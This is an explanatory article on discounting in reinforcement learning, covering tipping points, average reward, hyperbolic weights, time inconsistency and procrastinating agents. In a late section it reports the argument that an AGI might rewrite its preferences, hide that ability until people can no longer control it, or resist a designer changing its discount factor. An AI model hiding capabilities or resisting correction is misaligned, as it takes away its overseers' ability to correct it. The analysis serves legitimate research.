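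Barfuss and colleagues consider yearly discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99. On these figures, farmland gets the risky policy throughout that range, and the other two systems could get either policy. They offer the applications as illustrations, and a single tipping point is a drastic simplification of the climate.

They also judge policies by two standards besides optimality. A policy is safe if the system ends up staying in the prosperous state, and sustainable if every state the system keeps visiting has a value above some chosen minimum. The risky policy is never safe. When they varied all the parameters evenly, the most common disagreement between the three standards was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

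Discounting is only partly responsible for the conflict, which can persist at γ = 1. If collapse has a 2% chance per year and recovery a 20% chance, the risky policy has the higher long-run average reward, even though the system is degraded one year in eleven. An agent that maximises this reward will choose the risky policy at every γ. A designer who finds the degraded years unacceptable has to specify that separately from the reward. Barfuss and colleagues suggest constrained optimisation, which means maximising reward only among policies that are safe and sustainable. However, if the minimum acceptable value is above r_l, the cautious policy is safe but not sustainable, and no policy is both.

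Tests for this failure have to run longer than the delay. In the climate case, most ten-year trials of the risky policy would show high rewards and no collapse. Runs several times longer than the average time to collapse would show the damage, and repeating them at different values of γ would show how much of it comes from discounting. Learned policies do not always choose risky actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), a trained agent managed simulated ecosystems under slowly deteriorating conditions and kept most of them above their tipping point, while a growing number crossed it under a rule of thumb.

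### Tasks without a best policy

Many tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik and colleagues argue that discounting often fails to define a best policy for these continuing tasks. A policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate choice for every state. Large problems have too many states for that, so designers use function approximation, in which a compact formula such as a neural network sets the actions for many states at once. The formula may be unable to express the optimal policy. Each policy it can express may then have a higher return than the others from some states and a lower return from others, so that none of them is optimal.

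Take an invented case in which an agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, and its network can't tell them apart. Action x pays 3 in A and nothing in B. Action y pays nothing in A and 2 in B. With γ = 0.5, the results are:

| Policy | Return from A | Return from B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Always y | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

The first policy is better from A and the second is better from B, so neither is best from both, and choosing between the two actions at random doesn't produce a policy that is.

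To rank the policies, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues consider weighting states by the share of time the agent spends in them in the long run. If the agent's current state is drawn according to these shares, so is its state at every later step, and its expected reward at every step is the long-run average. The weighted return is then the average reward times (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the average divided by 1−γ. In the table, the weighted returns are 3 and 2, twice the average rewards. A different γ would change the multiplier but not the ranking. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers of continuing tasks should drop the discount and maximise average reward.

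Standard discounted algorithms such as Q-learning don't generally maximise average reward, so their behaviour depends on γ. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If the agent faces this choice every five steps, whichever option it takes, the second option gives twice the average reward, but a discounted agent picks the first unless γ exceeds about 0.84.

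Designers seldom know how far to raise γ, and Naik and colleagues note that many algorithms become unstable as it approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) says that function approximation can also fail over long horizons because the differences between actions become too small. If an agent earns about 1 per step, its values at γ = 0.999 are around 1,000. A mistake that loses one step's reward changes the value by about 0.1%, a difference that approximation error can easily hide.

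Dewanto and Gallagher challenge the claim that no best policy exists. They point out that discounted policy gradients, a common family of methods, maximise the expected return from a stated distribution of starting states, which gives every policy a single score. In the table's example, the best policy is to play x if the agent always starts in A, and y if it always starts in B. Naik and colleagues had already considered this option and rejected it because a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again. Once the designer specifies the starting states, the problem has a well-defined answer, but the policy it selects may perform badly for most of the agent's life.

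Average reward can't separate policies in a task that ends, such as the maze with one prize. Dewanto and Gallagher solve this by modelling the repetition of the task, so that reaching the exit sends the agent back to the start. If the return takes one step, leaving in 10 steps earns 1/11 per step and leaving in 1,000 earns 1/1,001. They also note that average-reward algorithms require an assumption about which states the agent can keep returning to, while discounted methods don't. With discounting, γ doesn't always have to be close to 1. In one of their grid-navigation tasks, a γ of about 0.83 was enough for the best average reward, and learning was faster there than at higher values.

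Hutter raises the more basic problem that the long-run average may not exist. Suppose an agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on. Its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Much of the theory also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, but Hutter points out that some real-world damage, such as losing an arm, is irreversible. Hutter doesn't defend a fixed γ either, because any effective horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

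A designer can check whether the choice of state weighting matters for a particular system by comparing the discounted returns of several trained policies from many states. If the same policy has the highest return from all of them, the weighting doesn't matter for that comparison. If the best policy varies by state, the designer has to choose between a start-state score and a long-run average before ranking the policies.

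### Preferences that no constant γ can express

All of this assumes that some reward function and some γ describe what the designer wants. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a case where no such pair does. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The designer values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

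Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 immediately and 70 after one more step. From the high path, going down is worth 70 immediately and 60 after one more step. With γ = 0.9, the extra step on the middle path must have a reward r such that r + 0.9 × 80 = 70, so r is −2. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1−0.9) = −20. The same calculation gives −30 for the high path. Pitis arrives at the same two values, which rank the middle path above the high one even though the designer prefers the high path. Changing γ doesn't help, because with these numbers the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path at every γ below 1.

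Pitis then asks what a rational agent's preferences must look like, and answers with seven axioms. They apply to prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory:

1. The agent never strictly prefers each of two prospects to the other.
2. If it doesn't prefer a first prospect to a second, or the second to a third, it doesn't prefer the first to the third.
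3. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them it prefers.
4. No prospect is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still outweighs everything else.

The other three concern time:

5. Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
6. The agent ranks plans the same way just before an action as just after it, before it learns the outcome (dynamic consistency).
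7. Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility as close as desired to that of never switching.

From these axioms, Pitis derives that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility from the next state)

This looks like the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor Γ can differ between states and actions. Dynamic consistency requires the utilities before and after an action to rank the remaining plans identically. Two expected-utility scales with the same ranking can differ only by an added constant, which is the reward here, and a positive multiplier, which is the discount factor. None of the axioms requires that multiplier to be the same everywhere. In the cliff example, we can reproduce all the utilities above with a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5 for each further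 step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875 on the middle path.

Γ can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Earlier economists ruled this out by requiring bounded utility for any sequence of events, including the same action repeated forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen. For example, a chess player doesn't need to value a game in which the same opening move occurs at every turn.

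A constant γ can still produce the right behaviour from an optimal agent. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is a reward function that gives the optimal policy its correct value. The rewards of −2 and −3 on the cliff come from this construction, and an optimal agent with those rewards goes down to the low path. But the construction requires the designer to know the optimal utilities already, and it can misrank suboptimal policies. If one half-trained agent were on the middle path and another on the high path, and neither had learned to jump, the reward function would score the worse one higher. This matters in practice because real agents often fall short of the optimum. A designer can test for the flaw by stating preferences between several bad options as well as good ones, fitting the rewards to some of those preferences, and checking whether the fitted rewards also match the rest.

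Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds one condition to the standard four: the past should not affect how an agent ranks possible futures. This again gives a reward and a multiplier for each transition. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) requires that each transition scale the strength of every preference about what follows by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. A constant γ is the special case in which the factor is below 1 and the same for every transition. Setting the factor to 1 on the way to a goal and 0 on arrival gives the undiscounted cost with a stopping action that Georgiev and colleagues recommend.

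These results keep the fourth axiom, under which enough ordinary reward can compensate for a small chance of any harm. A designer may not want that trade-off when the harm is a collapse. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the axiom and derives a ranked list of rewards, in which lower-ranked rewards matter only when the higher-ranked ones tie. The discount factors become matrices that can vary from one transition to the next.

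*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) studies a case that even a variable discount has trouble with, in which a designer discounts two objectives at different rates. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99 and the objectives have equal weight at the start. By step 50, the original plan gives the second objective 117 times the weight of the first. An agent that returned to equal weights at that point would abandon its plan. To stick to the plan, it has to track how much time has passed, so its reward can no longer depend only on the current state and action.

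## Choosing another shape and guarding against reversed plans

If an agent's discount weights are not powers of γ, its preference between two future rewards may change as they come closer, so it can abandon its plan even with a single objective. Designers may still have good reasons to use such weights, and some versions keep plans stable.

### What another shape offers

A constant γ reduces a reward's remaining weight by the same fraction with every further step of delay. A designer therefore can't use a single γ to make an agent hurry over the next few steps and still care about what happens in a thousand. Hyperbolic weights make this possible because the fraction shrinks as the delay grows. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with weights of 1/(1+t), one more step of delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but reduces the weight of a reward nine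 steps away by only an eleventh.

A hyperbolic agent can therefore be impatient in one choice and patient in another. In an example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid can head for one of six targets, between 2 and 12 moves away. The nearest target gives a reward of 40 or nothing with equal chances, and the next gives 70 or nothing. An agent that maximises its average return chooses the second target with γ = 0.8, but the nearest one with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+t). For a strongly risk-averse agent, the change of shape has the opposite effect. It chooses a certain reward of 20 eight moves away with γ = 0.8, but travels 12 moves for a reward of 30 or 40 with hyperbolic weights. The hyperbolic weights fall faster than the exponential ones over the first three steps and more slowly after the fourth.

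The attraction of power discounting is different: the designer doesn't have to pick a time-scale in advance.

### From an uncertain hazard to hyperbolic weights

The best-known argument for the hyperbolic shape starts from the risk that the agent won't live to collect its reward. Peter Sozou published it in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues set out the steps. Let s(t) be the probability that the agent survives until time t. An agent that is neutral about risk should multiply a reward at time t by s(t), since it gets the reward only if it survives. The hazard rate is the speed at which s(t) falls, relative to its current level. If the agent knows that this rate is a constant λ, then

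s(t) = e^(−λt) = γ^t, with γ = e^(−λ)

So a known, constant hazard implies exponential weights.

Now suppose that the hazard is constant but the agent doesn't know its size. The agent has to average the survival probability over all the hazards it considers possible. Sozou gives a hazard of λ the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes small hazards likelier than large ones. The average is

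s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1+kt)

which is the hyperbolic discount function.

An example with two possible risks shows why averaging bends the curve. Suppose the risk per step is either 10% or 1%, with equal chances. A reward one step away gets a weight of 0.945, the same as under a known risk of 5.5%. A reward 50 steps away gets a weight of 0.31, whereas a known risk of 5.5% would give it 0.06. If the agent survives 50 steps, the risk was almost certainly 1%, so the distant part of the curve falls by about 1% per step.

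Other beliefs about the hazard produce other curves. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes a family of gamma-distributed beliefs with mean μ and shape parameter n, for which the weights are (1 + μt/n)^(−n). At n = 1 this is the plain hyperbola. As n grows, the belief narrows around μ and the weights approach exponential ones. A designer with a rough estimate of the risk could choose n to match how uncertain that estimate is.

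Uncertainty about the size of the reward doesn't have this effect. Tannira and Bettencourt show that if a reward grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, an agent with risk aversion η treats it as growing at g − ησ²/2. With 5% growth, 20% volatility and a risk aversion of 2, the agent acts as if growth were 1%. This makes the agent less willing to wait, but by the same amount at every delay.

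The hazard argument also requires the agent to learn from having survived. Schultheis and colleagues derive the update. An agent that starts with weights of 1/(1+kt) expects a hazard of k at first and k/(1+kt) after surviving for t steps. It should then weight a reward at date τ by s(τ)/s(t), the probability of surviving to τ given that it has survived to t. For k = 1, an agent at date 9 should give a reward at date 10 a weight of 10/11. An agent that restarts the original curve at every date would give it a weight of 1/2, ignoring the evidence that its environment is fairly safe.

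The two ways of using the curve can lead to different choices. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent with weights of 1/(1+t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it measures the delays from that day, which makes the 16 worth 16 and the 30 worth 15, so it takes the 16. Economists call this a preference reversal. If the weights came from an uncertain hazard and the agent updated its belief about that hazard, Wednesday's weight on Tuesday would be (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The 30 would then be worth 20, and the agent would keep to its plan.

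Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model doesn't explain why humans and animals reverse choices they have already made. The model does explain why someone would be more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones. But as time passes and nothing goes wrong, the estimated hazard falls, so the decision-maker should become even more willing to wait.

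Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due in 5 hours, the blackberries are worth 14 and due in 10 hours, and each crop has a 5% chance of ripening in any given hour before it is due. Crows may eat the fruit, at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth 6.5 at the start and the blackberries 7.0. After four hours with nothing ripe, the raspberries are worth 9.1 and the blackberries 8.8, so the bird should switch. It discounts exponentially throughout, and switches because it has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen early. A designer who sees an agent change its mind should therefore check what it has learned before blaming the discount function.

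### Which discount functions keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which discount functions are time consistent. Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent deciding at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

w(k, t) = αₖ × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number as it ages, but it must not change the ratio between any two of them.

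The condition is sufficient because, as with exponential weights, multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans. It is necessary because any change in the ratio between two dates' weights allows a reversal. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, Tuesday's weight is 1.5 times Wednesday's on Monday, and twice Wednesday's on Tuesday. The agent will therefore reverse its choice whenever Wednesday's reward is between 1.5 and 2 times Tuesday's. The rewards in the example are 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, a ratio of 1.875. For any such change, an environment will produce a reversal if it offers two rewards whose ratio lies between the old and new ratios of the weights.

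The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent function of delay. This follows from the theorem because, when weights depend only on delay, a reward two steps away takes the weight for delay 1 once the agent is a step older. The ratios between rewards' weights therefore stay unchanged only if each weight is the same fraction of the weight at the previous delay, which makes the weights powers of a single number.

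Weights that depend on the date always satisfy the condition for time consistency, because the agent can use one fixed list of weights for its whole life. Power discounting, a fixed lifetime and even hyperbolic weights counted from the agent's first step are therefore time consistent. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights that depend on delay are not, and neither is a sliding horizon. An agent with power discounting becomes more patient with age but keeps to its first plan, which already allows for the change. It may plan to take small rewards for a while and then start working towards large ones.

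Raising or lowering γ during an agent's life can reverse its plans. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, consider an agent that must choose between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses γ = 0.95, and the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its γ drops to 0.75. The rewards are then worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it takes the 100. Discounting is exponential under both values of γ, but changing γ changes the weight of step 4 relative to step 3.

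Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as the return the agent loses by following its changing preferences, judged by its weights at the start. Let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights used at steps j and k, over all the dates still to come. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

loss ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)

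where t is the step after which the agent, on its original plan, expects no more than ε in discounted reward. If no two sets of weights differ by more than 0.0001 in total and everything of value lies within 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.01. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a consistent discount function at a great enough depth. The bound is nearly exact, since Lattimore and Hutter construct cases with almost that much loss. For weights of 1/(1+t) that slide with the agent, the difference between one step's weights and the next step's adds up to exactly 1. The bound then grows by at least one maximum reward per step and offers no protection.

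### Plans that the agent never carries out

A reversed plan may cost an agent a single reward, as on Tuesday. It can also repeat forever. Suppose a chore costs 6 and pays 10 one step later, and the agent may do it once, at any time. With weights of 1/(1+t), the plans are worth:

| When the agent does the chore | Value now |
|---|---|
| Now | −6 + 10/2 = −1 |
| In one step | −6/2 + 10/3 = 0.33 |
| In two steps | −6/3 + 10/4 = 0.50 |
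| In three steps | −6/4 + 10/5 = 0.50 |
| In four steps | −6/5 + 10/6 = 0.47 |

The agent plans to do the chore in two steps' time. The same table applies at every later step, so the agent keeps making the same plan and never does the chore.

For an exponential agent, doing the chore at once has a value of −6 + 10γ. Waiting d steps multiplies this value by γ^d, so if it is positive, acting at once is best. The agent therefore does the chore immediately if γ is above 0.6, and never does it or plans to if γ is below 0.6.

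An agent may put off a chore even when doing it now looks worthwhile. With quasi-hyperbolic weights (β = 0.7, δ = 0.99), doing the chore now is worth 0.93 and doing it one step later is worth 2.70, so the agent waits. A deadline would help this agent, because at the last possible step it would choose between 0.93 and zero and do the chore, but it wouldn't help the agent with weights of 1/(1+t), which would still value doing the chore at −1.

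Exponential agents can also put something off forever, but they plan to do so from the start. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent should postpone a loss as long as the loss grows at less than the discount rate. If a debt grows by 3% a year and the agent discounts at 5%, the best plan is never to pay. A designer can see this in the agent's first plan, whereas a procrastinator's first plan is misleading.

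Lattimore and Hutter give an environment in which a time-inconsistent agent earns no reward. At each step the agent can cash in or move right. The reward for cashing in is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one move, 3/4 after two, and (t+1)/(t+2) after t moves. An agent with a two-step sliding horizon gives equal weight to this step and the next and ignores everything later. At the start it prefers 2/3 in the next step to 1/2 now, so it moves right. It then prefers 3/4 in the next step to 2/3 now, so it moves right again, and this repeats forever. A longer sliding horizon doesn't help, because the agent always plans to cash in at the last step it can see.

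An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 compares values of γ^t(t+1)/(t+2), which are 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583 for the first four options. The third is the largest, so the agent moves right twice and collects a reward of 3/4. An undiscounted agent would always gain by waiting one more step, so it has no best plan, as with Hutter's growing prize.

Many game-playing programs use a sliding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead and repeating the search at every turn. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely fail seriously because, in most strategy games, rewards don't keep improving for a player who waits. A designer who uses a sliding horizon for another kind of task should check whether its rewards keep improving with waiting.

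### The AIXIjs experiment

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested three discount functions in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for general reinforcement learning agents. They gave the agent full knowledge of its environment to isolate the effect of discounting. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one place along a chain. The first five moves gave no reward, and the sixth gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 gave a total reward of 792, while always following the chain gave 33,000.

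The agent planned by sampling thousands of possible futures, up to 7 or 10 steps ahead. Lamont and colleagues recorded its plan at every step as a string of digits, with 0 for taking the 4 and 1 for moving along the chain. They counted an action as time inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

| Discounting | Setting | What the agent did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
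| Exponential | γ up to 0.4 | always took the 4 | 792 |
| Exponential | γ = 0.5 | switched between the two | not reported |
| Exponential | γ from 0.6 | always followed the chain | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | k below 1.8 | always took the 4 | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | k = 1.8 | took the 4, always planning to start the chain next | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | k above 1.8 | always followed the chain | 33,000 |
| Power | α = 1.01 | took the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly followed the chain | 15,412 |

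At k = 1.8, the plan at every step was 0111111000. The agent intended to take one more small reward and then collect the 1,000. The plan ends in zeros because the search covered only ten steps, too few to reach a second large reward. All 200 of the agent's actions counted as time inconsistent. It earned the same as an agent with no interest in the 1,000, so the rewards alone would not have revealed the difference. Lamont and colleagues found it only because they logged the plans, which any designer of a planning agent can do.

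The experiments showed no inconsistent actions with exponential or power discounting, as the theorem predicts. The power agent's behaviour changed completely over its life, but it still followed its earlier plans. More surprisingly, the hyperbolic agent was inconsistent at only one of the tested values of k. The theorem guarantees a reversal in some environment but not in every one, and in this environment the old and new discount weights usually favoured the same action.

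The thresholds are less trustworthy. Lamont and colleagues print the hyperbolic weights as 1/(1+kt), so a larger k should make the agent less patient, but in their results it became more patient. Under that formula, following the chain is the best plan at every value of k they tried, from 1 to 3. At k = 3, the reward of 1,000 has a weight of 1/16 and is worth 62.5, while six rewards of 4 are worth about 6.5. The procrastinating plan would become the best only when k reached about 8.

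The other thresholds have a similar problem. At γ = 0.5, the 1,000 is worth 31 and six small rewards are worth 8, so an exact planner would choose the 1,000. With the printed power weights, the 1,000 is worth about 164 at the first step, against less than 10 for the small rewards, so the agent should have been patient from the start. The search method, its settings or the code must have affected the results. The experiment demonstrates procrastination and growing patience well, but a designer can't use its values of γ, k or α to predict when another agent will switch.

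### Agents that plan around their later selves

Economists distinguish several kinds of agent with time-inconsistent preferences. A naive agent recalculates its best plan at every step and assumes it will follow that plan, as the procrastinators above did. A precommitted agent makes a plan once and forces its later selves to follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses its best action given that prediction.

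*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) compares the three using a smoker who weights a cost at delay t by 1/(1+t). The smoker can quit at some point and bear the cost of quitting, or keep smoking and bear a final cost in a painful death. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that quitting has a cost of 10 today, that this cost rises by 30% a year, and that a smoker who never quits bears the year-10 cost at death.

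| Smoker | Quits | Cost when paid | Cost as weighed in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | never | 137.9 | 12.5 |
| Precommitted | year 3 | 22.0 | 5.5 |
| Sophisticated | year 1 | 13.0 | 6.5 |

In year 0, quitting in three years looks best, and the precommitted smoker quits then. The naive smoker makes the same plan every year. The sophisticated smoker reasons backwards from death and finds that, from year 2 onwards, each year's self would rather leave the cost to the end. In year 1, quitting costs 13.0 and leaving it to the end would cost 137.9/10, or 13.8, so that year's self quits. The year-0 self foresees this and waits.

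Sophistication prevents the worst outcome here and leads to a lower final cost than precommitment. But the result depends heavily on details such as the year of death. If death came in year 9, the sophisticated smoker would quit at once. If it came in year 17, they would quit in year 8, at a cost of 81.6. To predict what such an agent will do now, a designer has to know when its task ends and solve the whole sequence of later decisions.

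Game theory treats the successive selves as players who each make one move. A policy is an equilibrium if no self can do better by changing its own move. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists in their setting, but there may be several. In the environment with the growing prize, an agent with a two-step horizon has exactly two equilibria. Its selves cash in at every odd step in one and at every even step in the other. Each self waits if the next one will cash in, and cashes in if the next one will wait. The agent earns 1/2 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in the other, while the naive agent earns zero. The first self could pick the better equilibrium by moving right, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the later selves will agree on which one they are playing.

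Gan and colleagues show that such an agent may choose an action that it would not choose if any one of its discount factors were held constant. In their example, an agent with a constant γ of 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one with a constant γ of 0.8 would move to a second state. If the agent uses 0.1 for the first step and 0.8 from then on, its equilibrium action is to move to a third state. This move earns a reward of 4 immediately and 3 per step afterwards, and it prevents the more patient later selves from choosing a path that begins with no reward.

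Finding the equilibrium can also be hard. For a constant γ, standard methods find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues prove that if the discount factor changes over time, no method can always decide in polynomial time whether a given first action belongs to an equilibrium. They provide an algorithm for cases where the discount factor converges to a limit at which no two policies tie. The agent then eventually adopts a fixed policy, and the algorithm works backwards from there. Approximate equilibria exist under weaker conditions.

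### Binding or rewriting the later self

An agent that expects to abandon its plan can restrict its later options. Strotz described people who put money into Christmas accounts early in the year because they would otherwise spend it in the summer. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss experiments from the 1970s in which pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could switch before the early portion arrived. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Few pigeons pecked it at first. Those that kept switching to the early portion were the most likely to start pecking the key in later rounds, and they then received the larger portion. The pigeons seem to have learned precommitment by trial and error, so a designer should not assume that it requires sophisticated reasoning.

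Miller and Yampolskiy apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with broad, human-like abilities. An AGI might be able to rewrite its own preferences, which people can hardly do. If it starts with weights of 1/(1+t), it can change them to

1/(1+t+m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. On Tuesday, one day after rewriting itself, the agent gives the 16 a weight of 1/2 and the 30 a weight of 1/3. They are worth 8 and 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits.

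The rewritten function satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition because it ties the curve to a date. It also ranks plans as an agent would if it used the same weights as its initial belief about an unknown hazard and updated that belief as it survived. Rewriting makes the agent's plans stable but also makes the agent more patient as it ages. At the moment of the change, one step of delay halves a reward's weight, but 99 periods later it reduces the weight by only 1%. A designer who chose the hyperbolic curve to make the agent heavily favour the near future would gradually lose that effect.

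If the agent can't rewrite itself, it may try to bind its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce the later self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self would know that its predecessor had been better able to decide, and might follow the old plan for fear of making a worse choice. They add that this is risky and would fail if the later self could face more situations than the earlier one could cover with instructions.

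Other work predicts that agents will not change their own preferences. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function (its measure of how good outcomes are) or its temporal discount. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a related result for agents that can make any change to their future policy or utility function. If such an agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function, it will make no change that affects how it behaves.

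Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting, so their disagreement with Miller and Yampolskiy is smaller than it looks. Under exponential discounting, the later self ranks plans exactly as the current self would like, so an agent that judges the future by its current preferences has nothing to gain from changing its later self. With a sliding hyperbolic function, the later self will rank some plans differently, which gives such an agent a reason to change it.

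Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an AGI might still not rewrite its preferences, at least at first. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It may be easier to bind its later self by other means. To avoid warning people, it might hide the ability until they can no longer control it. Or it might have something more urgent to do. Their last reason, which is unlikely to matter to present-day designers, is that clocks run at different rates near a black hole or close to the speed of light, so an agent whose preferences depend on elapsed time could manipulate those preferences by travelling.

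They conclude that time-inconsistent preferences would make an AGI much harder to predict, because an observer would have to know its discount function, whether it foresees its own reversals, and how it can prevent them. They also see a problem for alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match people's interests, because the agent's goals would not match even those of its later self. They urge programmers who can choose the utility function to pick a time-consistent one, which they expect to simplify the problem somewhat.

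The recommendation is sound but limited, and the paper supports it only with a conceptual argument. Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably, they would almost certainly be time inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. This follows only if training produces discount functions more or less at random, and they give no evidence that it does.

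A time-consistent function such as exponential discounting prevents conflict between an agent's current and future preferences, but the agent can still have a reason to resist a designer who wants to change them. Gan and colleagues' agent, planning with γ = 0.95, wants the 110 at step 4 and will lose it if its γ drops to 0.75 at step 1. Suppose the designer lowers γ after deciding that the agent looks too far ahead. If the agent foresees this change and judges it by its current preferences, it has the same motive to prevent it as a hyperbolic agent has to bind its later self.

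## Training an agent to follow the chosen function

Most of the agents described so far could compute their best plan exactly. A learned agent has to estimate the value of its options from experience, and most learning algorithms do this with a shortcut that works only with exponential discounting. Researchers have built several methods that follow other discount functions. Designers also lower γ during training for reasons unrelated to how patient they want the agent to be. In some recent work, the training process sets γ.

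### Why the usual recursion breaks

The shortcut is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then following its policy. After each step, temporal-difference (TD) learning moves this estimate towards the reward received plus γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

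TD learning works because the next state's value summarises all the rewards that follow in a single number. With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+t), that number isn't enough. Suppose the next state has a value of 3. That could come from a reward of 3 on arrival, a reward of 6 one step later or a reward of 9 two steps later. One step earlier, those rewards are worth 1.5, 2 and 2.25. An exponential agent would multiply the 3 by γ in every case, but a hyperbolic agent needs a different multiplier for each and can't work out which one to use from the value alone.

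*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) traces the problem to two properties. A discount function is multiplicative if the weight over a long delay equals the product of the weights over its parts. It is time homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay, not on the date. Only exponential weights have both properties.

Hyperbolic weights that depend on the delay from the agent's current time are homogeneous but not multiplicative. The weight at a delay of one is 1/2, so a multiplicative function would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 at a delay of two, but the hyperbolic weight there is 1/3. The multiplicative functions are also the time-consistent ones, so the recursion fails for the same functions that can reverse an agent's plans. Weights tied to the date, as in power discounting, keep a recursion, but its multiplier changes at every step, so the algorithm has to learn a value for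 each combination of state and time.

### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues found a way to keep TD learning. If γ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1+t), which is 1/2 after one step and 1/3 after two. A weighted average gives any other hyperbola:

∫ w(γ)γ^t dγ = 1/(1+kt), with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A small k puts most of the weight on patient discount factors. At k = 0.05, for example, values of γ above 0.9 carry 88% of it. Since a return is a sum of weighted rewards, the same average turns exponential values into hyperbolic ones. The algorithm has four steps:

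1. Choose a finite set of discount factors, with more of them near 1.
2. Learn a separate set of action values for each one by ordinary Q-learning. A single neural network can do this, with shared layers and a small output layer for each γ.
3. Add up the values of each action, multiplying each by w(γ) and by the gap to the next discount factor.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

Averaging Q-values learned for different discount factors γ only approximates hyperbolic discounting. The averaging is exact for a fixed policy, but Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally for each γ. The output for γ = 0.5 may be the value of later stopping for a small reward, while the output for γ = 0.99 is the value of walking past it. The average can then be higher than the value any single policy would achieve.

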